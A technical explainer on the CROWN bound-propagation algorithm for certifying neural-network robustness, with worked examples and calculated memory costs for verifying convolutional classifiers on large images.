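# CROWN and linear bound propagation on large images: memory cost and loose bounds

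## What CROWN computes

CROWN is an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the outputs of a neural network when its input may vary within a known set. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced it to prove that classifiers are robust, meaning that no small change to an input can alter the class the network assigns to it. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are images that the network misclassifies even though they differ from a correctly classified photograph by too little for a person to notice. An attack algorithm can find such images, but if it fails, there may still be adversarial examples among the images it didn't try. Checking every image is infeasible. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each may move by up to two of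 its 255 steps in either direction, there are up to 5^3072 images to check, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

The perturbation set is the set of inputs that the proof must cover. It is usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around a given image x₀, meaning every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in x₀ by at most ε. CROWN also handles the other ℓp balls with p ≥ 1, such as the ℓ2 ball, which limits the Euclidean distance from x₀.

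A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Each wrong class has a margin, which is the correct class's score minus that class's score. The network is robust on the perturbation set if every margin stays above zero throughout the set. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states this problem as finding the minimum of a function over a set, and a verifier tries to prove that the minimum is positive. The usual summary for a test set is verified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Verified error is the remaining share.

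Finding the exact minimum is hard because exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (the activation function that outputs max(0, z)). Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest successful ℓ1 perturbation of an n-neuron ReLU network to within a factor of 0.99 ln n.

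Fast verifiers therefore compute only a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the true minimum is too, which completes the proof. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too low. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it proves or disproves every claim given enough time. CROWN on its own is sound but incomplete.

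### Interval bound propagation

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes one lower and one upper number per neuron forward through the network. Take a layer that computes z = Wa + b, and suppose the entries of a lie between l′ and u′. Write W⁺ for the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. Then z lies between

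l = W⁺l′ + W⁻u′ + b  and  u = W⁺u′ + W⁻l′ + b.

Multiplying by a weight keeps the lower and upper bounds in order if the weight is positive and swaps them if it is negative. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so an input between l and u gives an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and these become the input bounds for the next layer. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

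A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show what IBP loses. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The exact range of y is [0, 2]. When z₁ and z₂ are both positive, y equals z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, and when only one is positive, y equals that one, so y is at most 2 in either case. IBP correctly finds that z₁ and z₂ each lie in [−2, 2], so it bounds each ReLU output by [0, 2] and their sum by [0, 4], which has an upper end twice the true maximum. z₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. IBP misses this because it keeps only an interval for each neuron and discards the fact that both depend on the same x₂.

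### Two lines around a ReLU

CROWN keeps track of that dependence by bounding neurons with linear functions of the inputs. Affine layers, including convolutions, only multiply by weights and add, so they keep these bounds linear. Activation functions are nonlinear, so CROWN replaces each with a linear relaxation, a pair of lines that enclose the function for every z between l and u. Here z is the neuron's pre-activation, its value before the activation function, and l and u are known bounds on z.

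For a ReLU there are three cases. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and its output is exactly z. If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0. Only when l < 0 < u is there anything to approximate, and the neuron is then called unstable. Its upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Its lower line passes through the origin:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz,  for any α between 0 and 1.

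Every such α gives a valid lower bound, because αz is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. The upper line is the lowest possible straight line above the ReLU on the interval, but there is no single best lower line, because a slope of 1 is exact for positive z and loose for negative z, and a slope of 0 is the reverse.

Fast-Lin, the algorithm of Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues let the two slopes differ and proposed an adaptive rule that sets the lower slope α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2. The area is linear in α, so it always reaches its minimum at α = 0 or α = 1. The rule is a sensible heuristic for a single neuron, but it does not guarantee the tightest bound on the final output. α-CROWN chooses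 the slopes by optimisation instead.

CROWN bounds smooth activation functions in the same way. Where tanh or the sigmoid is concave over the whole interval, the upper line is a tangent and the lower line is a chord, and where the function is convex, the chord is the upper line and the tangent is the lower one. If the interval straddles zero, CROWN uses tangents that pass through an end point of the curve and finds the points of contact by binary search.

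### The backward pass

With a pair of lines for every neuron, CROWN works from the output back to the pixels. Suppose the aim is a lower bound on a margin f. The margin is the difference of two scores, so its weights are the difference of two rows of the last layer's weight matrix, and

f = Σⱼ Aⱼ ReLU(zⱼ) + c.

Folding the subtraction into the last layer this way gives a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately, because terms that the scores share cancel before CROWN approximates anything.

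The first step removes the ReLUs, and the sign of each coefficient Aⱼ decides which line takes the neuron's place. If Aⱼ is positive or zero, a lower bound on ReLU(zⱼ) gives a lower bound on the product, so CROWN substitutes the lower line. If Aⱼ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality and CROWN has to substitute the upper line. The outcome is

f ≥ Σⱼ Aⱼdⱼzⱼ + c′.

Here dⱼ is the slope of the chosen line, which is 1 for an always-active neuron and 0 for an always-inactive one. The new constant c′ equals c minus the sum of Aⱼuⱼlⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ) over the unstable neurons with negative coefficients. Each term is positive because Aⱼ and lⱼ are both negative, so subtracting it lowers the bound.

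The second step substitutes z = Wa + b, where a is now the output of the previous layer. This substitution is exact. If D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes dⱼ, the coefficients become ADW and the constant becomes c′ + ADb. The bound now has the same form as before, but in terms of the previous layer's output, and CROWN repeats the two steps until the bound is in terms of the pixels. To bound several quantities at once, CROWN gives each one its own row in the coefficient matrix A. The signs of the coefficients can differ between rows, so CROWN may use a neuron's lower line in one bound and its upper line in another.

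What remains is a single linear function of the image,

f(x) ≥ g·x + k  for every x in the perturbation set,

and its minimum has a closed form. Write x = x₀ + δ, where δ is the perturbation. By Hölder's inequality, g·δ can fall no lower than −ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the q-norm of g and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lower bound on f is therefore

g·x₀ + k − ε‖g‖.

For an ℓ∞ ball, q equals 1 and ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the pixel coefficients. The minimum occurs where every pixel moves by the full ε against the sign of its coefficient. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length. The computation needs no optimisation solver. The same procedure with the two lines exchanged gives an upper bound on f.

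In the two-neuron network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both ReLUs enter y with coefficient +1, and the upper bound therefore uses both upper lines:

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ has cancelled, which could not happen under IBP. The lower bound uses both lower lines. With the same slope α for each neuron,

y ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

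Slopes of 0 give the range [0, 3], and slopes of 1 give [−2, 3].

| Method | Range of y |
|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] |
| IBP | [0, 4] |
| CROWN, lower slopes 0 | [0, 3] |
| CROWN, lower slopes 1/2 (Fast-Lin's choice) | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN, lower slopes 1 (the adaptive rule's choice) | [−2, 3] |

Since u = |l| here, the adaptive rule selects slopes of 1 and produces a lower bound of −2, which is worse than the 0 that IBP finds with far less computation. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that IBP is a special case of CROWN that bounds each ReLU with horizontal lines, at max(0, l) below and max(0, u) above. CROWN therefore cannot give a looser result than IBP if its lines are at least as close to the ReLU as these everywhere on the interval. For an unstable neuron, that requires a lower slope of 0. The adaptive rule breaks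 this condition whenever it chooses 1, so it can give looser bounds than IBP on other networks too. On normally trained networks, Lyu and colleagues still found that the adaptive rule was usually tighter.

Whether such differences matter depends on the claim. To prove y < 3.5, the margin 3.5 − y must have a positive lower bound. CROWN's lower bound is 0.5 and IBP's is −0.5, so only CROWN proves the claim. The claim y < 2.5 is also true, but CROWN can't prove it because its lower bound on the margin is −0.5. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. When x₁ = 1, z₁ and z₂ are nonnegative and sum to 2, so at least one of them lies strictly inside its interval, where the upper line is above the ReLU.

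### Why hidden layers need passes of their own

Every line in the backward pass depends on its neuron's intermediate bounds, l and u, which must be computed before the pass begins. In the two-neuron network, the closed form gives these bounds directly and exactly because z₁ and z₂ are linear functions of the inputs. Neurons in deeper layers depend on the outputs of other ReLUs, so bounding them is the same kind of problem as bounding the network's output.

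CROWN bounds a hidden neuron by treating its pre-activation as the network's output and running a backward pass from there to the pixels, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. It has to work through the layers in order, because each backward pass needs the lines for the ReLUs in all earlier layers, and those lines depend on the earlier layers' bounds. The first layer's bounds come directly from the closed form, and the pass from the margins can start only once the last hidden layer has been bounded. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound of O(mn³) operations for one layer's pass and O(m²n³) for the whole computation. The method needs a lot of memory because a pass from a hidden layer carries one row of coefficients for every neuron in that layer, whereas a pass from the margins of a ten-class problem carries only nine rows.

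Any sound intermediate bounds, including those from IBP, keep the final result sound, but looser bounds give a looser relaxation. Suppose the example has one more neuron, z₃ = y − 3.5, followed by a ReLU. With IBP's range for y, z₃ lies in [−3.5, 0.5], so the neuron is unstable. Its upper line is (z₃ + 3.5)/8, or y/8, and a backward pass through that line bounds the neuron's output by 3/8. With CROWN's range for y, [0, 3], z₃ lies in [−3.5, −0.5], so the neuron is inactive on the whole perturbation set and its output is exactly 0. In a deep network, each loose interval widens the relaxations of the layers that follow, so the intermediate bounds often determine whether the last pass succeeds.

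Implementations can combine the two methods. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ program that first runs IBP through the entire network to find neurons that are already stable. Luna then tightens the bounds of the unstable neurons with backward passes and finishes with the pass from the output.

### Where the method came from

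Several groups arrived at nearly the same computation within about a year. Fast-Lin appeared in April 2018. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had meanwhile derived a bound from the dual of a linear program, a second optimisation problem whose feasible solutions each give a valid lower bound on the first. Weng and colleagues observed that, for one particular choice of dual variables, this method gives the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin, although the reasoning is quite different. Later in 2018, CROWN allowed the two lines to have different slopes and supported general activation functions. DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, came from program analysis, where the standard technique is to track a set that contains every value a program can reach. Salman and colleagues placed all of these methods in a single framework of convex relaxations, and LeCates and Wu treat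 the CROWN and DeepPoly analyses as equivalent.

The two 2018 papers from Weng, Zhang and their colleagues address a slightly different problem from the one above, which is to find how large ε can become before the proof fails. The intermediate bounds change with ε, and the lines change with them, so no formula gives the answer directly. The algorithms search for it by bisection and recompute every layer's bounds at each trial value. On a small classifier of handwritten digits with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, while the true smallest adversarial perturbation, computed with Reluplex, was 0.078. CROWN's adaptive slopes enlarged the certified radius by up to 26 per cent over Fast-Lin. The largest gain was on a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes), where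 the average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169 and the time per image rose from 9 to about 17 seconds on one processor core. All the networks in the CROWN experiments were fully connected, without the convolutional layers that most image classifiers use.

The main software library built on CROWN is auto_LiRPA, a Python library that derives CROWN-style bounds automatically for networks written in PyTorch, much as PyTorch derives gradients. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA to compute bounds and adds optimised slopes and branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases and bounds each one. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that α,β-CROWN won that year's VNN-COMP, the field's international verification competition. NeuralSAT uses the same library, and according to LeCates and Wu, these two verifiers took the top two places in the two competitions before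 their paper. Such tools use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

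## Where the memory goes

CROWN uses most of its memory to compute the intermediate bounds, which are the bounds on hidden neurons. To bound the neurons in hidden layer k, it starts a pass at that layer. When the pass reaches layer v, its coefficient matrix A has one row for each of the nₖ neurons in layer k and one column for each of the nᵥ neurons in layer v. The image counts as layer 0, so n₀ is the number of brightness values.

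CROWN can discard each of these matrices after using it to compute the next one. When the pass reaches the pixels, CROWN computes the numerical bounds l and u and can discard the last matrix too, because later layers need only l and u. Peak memory therefore depends on the largest single matrix. Lyu and colleagues give it as O(max nₖnᵥ), where the maximum is over all pairs of different layers. In most image classifiers, the largest product comes from layers near the input, where the resolution is still high.

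Depth mostly increases running time. Layer k needs k matrices, one for each earlier layer, counting the image as a layer, so a network of m layers needs 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2 of them. A 4-layer network needs 10 matrices and a 34-layer network needs 595. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the number. If every layer has n neurons, computing each matrix takes about n³ operations, so the total is O(m²n³), as given in the original CROWN paper.

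Running the network on one image takes O(mn²) operations, where mn is the number of neurons in the network. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) concludes that CROWN is about mn times slower. This is because CROWN pushes one row back through the network for every neuron, and each row takes about as much computation as running the network once.

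### Why backpropagation is so much cheaper

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also works from the output towards the input and multiplies by the same weights. It starts from a single number, the training loss, so at a layer with 65,536 neurons it carries 65,536 numbers per image, or 262 kilobytes. A CROWN pass that started at another layer of the same size carries 65,536 times as many numbers. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) draws this contrast for DeepPoly, whose backward pass has the same structure as CROWN's. Backpropagation usually starts only at the last layer, whereas DeepPoly has to start at every layer, and the intermediate layers of a convolutional network typically have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last.

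Bound propagation uses most of its memory to compute intermediate bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, calls backward propagation lightweight and puts its runtime close to that of a gradient pass. Such descriptions are usually about the final pass, and they are fair for a pass that starts from a few outputs and already has its intermediate bounds. The tutorial also notes that the simplest and tightest way to get those bounds is to apply the same algorithm recursively. In Luna, according to LeCates and Wu, each intermediate pass starts from an identity matrix. For a layer of 65,536 neurons, storing that matrix in full would take 17 gigabytes, before the first multiplication.

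### The dense case in numbers

The figures in this table are calculated, not measured. They assume that a program stores every matrix entry, including zeros, as a 32-bit (4-byte) number. The layer is convolutional, with 64 channels at full image resolution, so it has 64 neurons per pixel. The last column is for the final pass of a ten-class problem, which has nine margins.

| Image | Neurons in the layer | Matrix from the layer to the pixels | Matrix between two such layers | Matrix from nine margins to the layer |
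|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 65,536 | 0.8 GB | 17 GB | 2.4 MB |
| 64 × 64 | 262,144 | 13 GB | 275 GB | 9.4 MB |
| 224 × 224 | 3,211,264 | 1.9 TB | 41 TB | 116 MB |

Doubling the side of the image gives every such layer four times as many neurons. Both dimensions of the matrix grow by that factor, so the matrix becomes 16 times as large. Going from 32 to 224 pixels multiplies the side by 7 and the matrix by 7⁴, or 2,401, which takes it from 17 gigabytes to 41 terabytes. A GPU with 16 times the memory can therefore only handle images that are twice as wide. Time grows even faster than memory, because one dense multiplication takes n³ operations, and doubling the side multiplies that number by 64.

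The table counts one matrix at a time. A program that computes lower and upper bounds in the same pass needs two matrices, and it keeps the old and new versions of each in memory while it multiplies. For the 32-by-32 image, those four matrices take 69 gigabytes. The final pass takes little memory in the table only because there are nine margins. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 margins, and on a 224-by-224 image its matrix from the margins to the first layer would take 12.8 gigabytes.

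The network itself is tiny by comparison. A convolution from 64 channels to 64 channels with 3-by-3 filters has 36,864 weights, not counting biases, which take up 147 kilobytes in total. It is this small because each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer and every position uses the same weights. The convolution's full matrix would consist almost entirely of zeros and repeated values, and verifiers can save a great deal of memory by exploiting this structure.

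Early implementations made use of the structure of convolutions poorly or not at all. Zhang and colleagues explained in 2019 that GPUs had no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutions with a diagonal matrix of slopes between them. Existing programs either unfolded at least one of the convolutions into a full matrix or used general sparse matrix operations, which ran poorly on GPUs.

### What CROWN needed in practice

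In 2021 Lyu and colleagues reported that CROWN needed more than the 12 gigabytes on their GPU to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. One dense matrix between two layers of about 55,000 neurons each would fill that memory. CROWN also exceeded the GPU's memory on a larger convolutional network, and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. On a handwritten-digit classifier that did fit on the GPU, CROWN averaged 0.25 seconds per image and IBP averaged 0.006.

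Müller and colleagues ran into the same limit on a 16-gigabyte GPU, where the GPU version of CROWN available at the time ran out of memory on most of their test networks. They reported that it failed at about 170,000 neurons. They then wrote GPUPoly, which computes DeepPoly's bounds but skips the zeros and can process the rows in chunks. On the same card, GPUPoly handled ResNet34, an image classifier with 34 layers and 967,000 neurons, even though it stores each coefficient as an interval to guard against rounding errors, which doubles the memory it needs.

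The 12-gigabyte figure therefore reflects the software of its day, and a different program could compute bounds of the same quality in far less memory. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several DeepPoly implementations, including GPUPoly and the current auto_LiRPA, which stores convolutional coefficients in a compact form. The largest network in their tests that any existing implementation completed was again ResNet34. Their own program, Scepter, also completed ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. VGG-16 begins with two layers of exactly the size in the table's last row, for which a dense matrix would need 41 terabytes. Completing the analysis means only that the program returned bounds, which may still be too loose to prove anything.

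Fully connected networks have no such zeros to skip, so quadratic growth is easy to see in them. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured the peak memory of CROWN in auto_LiRPA on networks whose hidden layers all have the same width. With four layers, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 neurons raised the peak from 3.8 to 14.8 gigabytes, a factor of 3.9.

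These measurements also show how much memory the asymptotic formula leaves out. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 takes only 67 megabytes. In the smaller network, auto_LiRPA had already allocated 2.3 gigabytes before it computed any bounds, and the computation added another 1.5, enough to hold more than 20 such matrices. Going from four layers to eight raised the peak from 3.8 to 16.7 gigabytes, although in theory depth should add little beyond the extra weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a simplified model of memory as the weights plus a few coefficient matrices, and they attribute the excess in their measurements to buffers that the library allocates in advance, graph metadata and fragmented memory. A user can predict from the largest product nₖnᵥ how memory will grow with layer size, but it is a poor guide to how many gigabytes a particular run will take.

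### The stored slopes of α-CROWN

α-CROWN has a second large cost. Plain CROWN works out each neuron's lower slope from l and u when it needs it, so it has no reason to store the slopes. α-CROWN treats them as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent over many repetitions of the backward pass, so it has to keep them from one repetition to the next. It also needs many sets of them. The slope that gives the best bound on one margin may be a poor choice for another, and a verifier that wants the tightest bound on each has to store separate slopes for each.

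Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the size of this store as layers × specifications × batch × neurons. A specification is a quantity to be bounded, such as a margin, and the batch is the number of problems the GPU works on at once. For a single image, with 230,000 neurons, nine margins and one slope for each pair of neuron and margin, the slopes take about 8 megabytes (again by arithmetic). A batch of 1,000 problems needs 8 gigabytes. If the verifier also optimises the intermediate bounds and gives each hidden neuron its own slopes, the number of specifications rises from nine to the number of neurons in the layer. For two layers of 65,536 neurons, the slopes would then fill another 17 gigabytes, as much as the dense coefficient matrix.

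Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this memory use in June 2026 with α,β-CROWN. Their first network classifies images from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It has about 1.5 megabytes of weights, and they put its slopes at about 1.5 gigabytes, a thousand times as much. That figure is for a batch of 4,096 subproblems, for which peak memory, including everything else on the GPU, was 1,537 megabytes. With a batch of 512, the peak was 212 megabytes. Each additional subproblem therefore takes about 0.37 megabytes, and the memory that doesn't depend on the batch is about 20 megabytes.

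The second network, a large ResNet for CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), used over 4 gigabytes for slopes and 95 megabytes for weights. α-CROWN proved the property before the verifier had split anything, so branch and bound did not add to the memory use. A classifier with 100 classes can have up to 99 margins to bound, and a large network has many neurons that need slopes.

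These experiments divided the weights between two GPUs to save memory, and the results are good evidence that weights are not the main use of memory in these networks. Each GPU's peak memory rose by 4 megabytes on the MNIST network and by about 31 megabytes on the large ResNet, because exchanging the weights took more memory than dividing them saved. The same technique reduced the peak by 34 to 39 per cent when plain CROWN ran on wide, fully connected networks, where the weights are a large part of the total.

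### What gradients and subproblems add

Optimising the slopes also keeps the coefficient matrices in memory for longer. Each step of the backward pass multiplies a coefficient Aⱼ by a slope dⱼ. The derivative of that product with respect to dⱼ is Aⱼ, so computing the gradient requires the value Aⱼ had at that step. PyTorch's automatic differentiation therefore saves the matrices during the pass and releases them only after it has worked back through the whole computation. As a result, α-CROWN needs enough memory for all the matrices in the pass, whereas plain CROWN needs only enough for the largest one.

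Saving the matrices for the final pass usually takes a manageable amount of memory, since it adds one number per margin for each neuron in the network. A pass that starts at a wide hidden layer can need far more memory than is available. If such a pass goes back through four layers and each dense matrix takes about 17 gigabytes, the saved matrices alone take about 69. The slopes also take extra memory, because Adam, a common algorithm for gradient-based optimisation, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Together with its gradient and these averages, each slope takes the space of four numbers.

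Branch and bound then multiplies much of this by the number of subproblems. Each subproblem restricts some neurons to one side of zero, which changes the bounds and the best slopes, so each one needs its own copy of both. The GPU bounds many subproblems at once because it would otherwise sit mostly idle, and those that remain unsolved have to be stored until their turn comes. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) gives a rough upper limit on the total:

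S₀ + R·s + W(b).

S₀ is the memory for the network and the first attempt at the whole problem, R is the largest number of subproblems stored at once, s is the space each one takes, and W(b) is the working memory for a batch of b subproblems. A user who runs out of memory will normally try a smaller batch, but this reduces only W(b). It doesn't help if the network is too large for the first attempt or if too many unsolved subproblems accumulate. There are up to 2^U ways to fix the signs of U unstable neurons, or more than a billion for 30 neurons, so the number of stored subproblems can become enormous in the worst case. A search that stores fewer subproblems at a time can use much less memory.

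Memory can run out even on small images. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, α,β-CROWN was run on two MNIST classifiers that had been trained for robustness at ε = 0.1 and were tested at ε = 0.15. On both, it ran out of memory before reaching the limit of 120 seconds per property, and smaller batches also failed. The paper's own method, which solves one relaxation of fixed size and never splits the problem, finished on all 300 test images for both networks but certified only 8.00 per cent of them on one and 7.33 per cent on the other. The paper acknowledges that α,β-CROWN might have finished with more memory or different settings.

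## Saving memory without changing the bounds

Most entries in a convolutional network's coefficient matrices are zero, and many of the rows belong to neurons whose bounds don't need to be tightened. A program that leaves out both gets the same final bounds with far less memory. If the remaining data still doesn't fit in memory, the program can process the rows a few at a time or divide the work between several GPUs.

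### Why the rows are mostly zeros

A backward pass that starts from a convolutional neuron gives nonzero coefficients only to the window of the previous layer that the neuron takes as input, usually 3 by 3 positions across all channels. The ReLU step only rescales the coefficients, so zeros stay zeros. The next convolution replaces each neuron in the window with a window of its own. These windows overlap heavily, so the region with nonzero coefficients grows slowly.

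Müller and colleagues call this region the neuron's dependence set and built GPUPoly around it. It is a square block that includes every channel. If the block is W positions wide at one layer, its width one layer closer to the image is

W_next = (W − 1)·stride + filter size.

The stride is the number of positions the filter moves between one neuron and its neighbour. For W adjacent neurons, the first and last filters start W − 1 strides apart, so the block they cover is W − 1 strides plus one filter width. The calculation starts from a single neuron, where W = 1. In an example from Müller and colleagues, going backward through a 3-by-3 filter and then a 2-by-2 filter, both with stride 1, widens the block from 1 to 3 and then to 4. Each of the two earlier layers has two channels, so the neuron needs 18 coefficients instead of 50 for the first layer reached and 32 instead of 72 for the second.

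GPUPoly stores each row as a small dense block of exactly this size. It calculates the position of the block's corner from the neuron's position and the strides of the layers in between, so it doesn't have to store where the block belongs. The earlier CPU version of DeepPoly also skipped the zeros, but it stored an index next to every coefficient, which works poorly on GPUs.

To move a block B back through a convolution with filter weights F and stride s, GPUPoly starts with a larger block B′ full of zeros. For each position (w, h) in B, each filter offset (f, g) and each channel c of the earlier layer, it performs the update

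B′[ws + f, hs + g, c] += Σ_d B[w, h, d]·F[f, g, d, c],

where the sum runs over the channels d of the later layer. This is a transposed convolution, the same operation that carries gradients back through a convolutional layer in training, except that GPUPoly performs it separately for every row. The GPU handles different rows and different channels c in parallel. The work inside each block is dense multiplication, at which GPUs are fast.

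Residual networks such as ResNet34 have blocks in which the computation splits into two branches and adds the results together. GPUPoly takes the coefficients back through each branch separately and adds the two sets where the branches split. The two sets may have different widths, so GPUPoly lines them up before adding them.

auto_LiRPA has an equivalent format called "patches", which keeps a small patch of coefficients for each neuron in place of a full row. The change log of auto_LiRPA dates its memory-efficient GPU code for convolutional layers to 31 October 2020, so the code may be newer than the version that ran out of memory in the GPUPoly experiments. The alternative is "matrix" mode, which stores full matrices. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation of a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, describes patches as efficient but not available for every architecture, and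 matrix mode as slow but more general. It lists patches as the default. LeCates and Wu, who ran auto_LiRPA directly, describe its default as matrix mode with a heuristic that switches to patches. A user who runs out of memory on a convolutional network should therefore check which mode the program is using.

### How far this goes on VGG-16

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five groups, with a pooling layer after each group and three fully connected layers at the end. All its convolutions use 3-by-3 filters with stride 1, so each one adds 2 to the width of the block. Each pooling layer takes the largest value in a 2-by-2 window with stride 2, so it doubles the width.

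For a neuron in conv1_2, the second convolution of the first group, the width goes from 1 to 3 at conv1_1 and 5 at the pixels. Its row has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 pixel coefficients, while a dense row has 150,528. For a neuron in conv3_3, the last convolution of the third group, the widths are

1, 3, 5, 7, 14, 16, 18, 36, 38, 40,

which gives 40 × 40 × 3 = 4,800 pixel coefficients.

The next table applies the recurrence to the last layer of each group. The figures are calculated, not measured. They assume 4 bytes per coefficient and one matrix in memory at a time, with all its rows stored at once. They count every block in full, even if it extends past the edge of the image.

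| Pass starts at | Neurons | Block width at the pixels | Blocks at the pixels | Blocks at conv1_1 | Dense matrix at conv1_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 3,211,264 | 5 | 1.0 GB | 7.4 GB | 41 TB |
| conv2_2 | 1,605,632 | 14 | 3.8 GB | 59 GB | 21 TB |
| conv3_3 | 802,816 | 40 | 15 GB | 297 GB | 10 TB |
| conv4_3 | 401,408 | 92 | 41 GB | 832 GB | 5.2 TB |
| conv5_3 | 100,352 | 196 | 46 GB | 967 GB | 1.3 TB |

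A pass needs more memory than the pixel figures show. A pass from conv3_3 ends with 15 gigabytes of coefficients at the pixels, but it needs 297 gigabytes one step earlier, at conv1_1. The block there is slightly narrower, at 38 positions, but the coefficients take more memory because the layer has 64 channels and the image has only three.

Block storage uses about 5,600 times less memory than a dense matrix for the pass from conv1_2, 35 times less from conv3_3 and 1.3 times less from conv5_3. The saving shrinks because the blocks widen while the image size stays fixed. From conv5_3, a block is 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, so there are relatively few zeros to leave out.

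The saving doesn't extend to fully connected layers. Each neuron in these layers depends on every neuron of the previous layer, so its row has no zeros to leave out. The first fully connected layer in VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons, and their full rows at conv1_1 take 53 gigabytes. That is less than for most of the convolutional layers, but only because this layer has so few rows.

As long as the blocks are smaller than the image, doubling the side of the image multiplies memory by 4 with block storage, compared with 16 with dense storage. Block size depends only on the filters and strides, so the larger image has four times as many rows of the same length. On small images, the blocks soon cover the whole image. The 40-pixel block of conv3_3 would already be wider than a CIFAR-10 image, so in deep networks for such images, block storage helps mainly with passes from the early layers.

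### Skipping stable neurons

If a fast method has already shown that a neuron is stable, the neuron's lines are exact and tighter bounds would not change them. A program can therefore leave that neuron's row out of the backward pass without changing the final bounds.

GPUPoly first runs IBP through the whole network. At each ReLU layer, it then copies only the rows of unstable neurons into a smaller matrix and records which neuron each row belongs to. Each GPU thread checks one row, and a running count across the threads gives the position of each copied row, so the new matrix has no gaps. After the backward pass, GPUPoly writes the results back to the right neurons and repeats IBP from that layer onwards, which may show that more neurons in later layers are stable. It also recalculates numerical bounds during the backward pass and drops a row as soon as its neuron turns out to be stable.

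GPUPoly saves memory in proportion to the share of rows it removes. If 90 per cent of the neurons in conv3_3 were stable, the 297 gigabytes at conv1_1 would fall to about 30. If none were stable, GPUPoly would do all the work of the original algorithm plus some checks that take negligible time.

Luna uses the same idea for whole layers. It skips the backward pass if IBP finds no unstable neurons in the layer, or if every operation before the layer is affine and IBP is already exact. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. Both programs finished all 200 CIFAR-100 problems from the 2025 VNN-COMP with the same average bound width, 4.23, but Luna took 13 seconds per problem and auto_LiRPA took 25. These runs also optimised the slopes, and LeCates and Wu did not measure how much of the time difference came from skipping.

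### Processing the rows in chunks

The rows of a coefficient matrix don't depend on each other. A program can therefore propagate one chunk of rows back to the pixels, keep the resulting bounds l and u, and discard the coefficients before starting on the next chunk. GPUPoly does this when the matrix is too large for the GPU. For conv3_3, a chunk of 10,000 rows takes 3.7 gigabytes at conv1_1, and 81 chunks cover the layer.

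Chunking removes the hard limit on memory but doesn't reduce the computation. The step from conv1_2 back to conv1_1 alone takes about 38 trillion multiplications for all the rows of conv3_3. The dense version would take about 8 million trillion, which would be impractical even in chunks. Smaller chunks also give the GPU less work to do in parallel, so below some size it will run more slowly.

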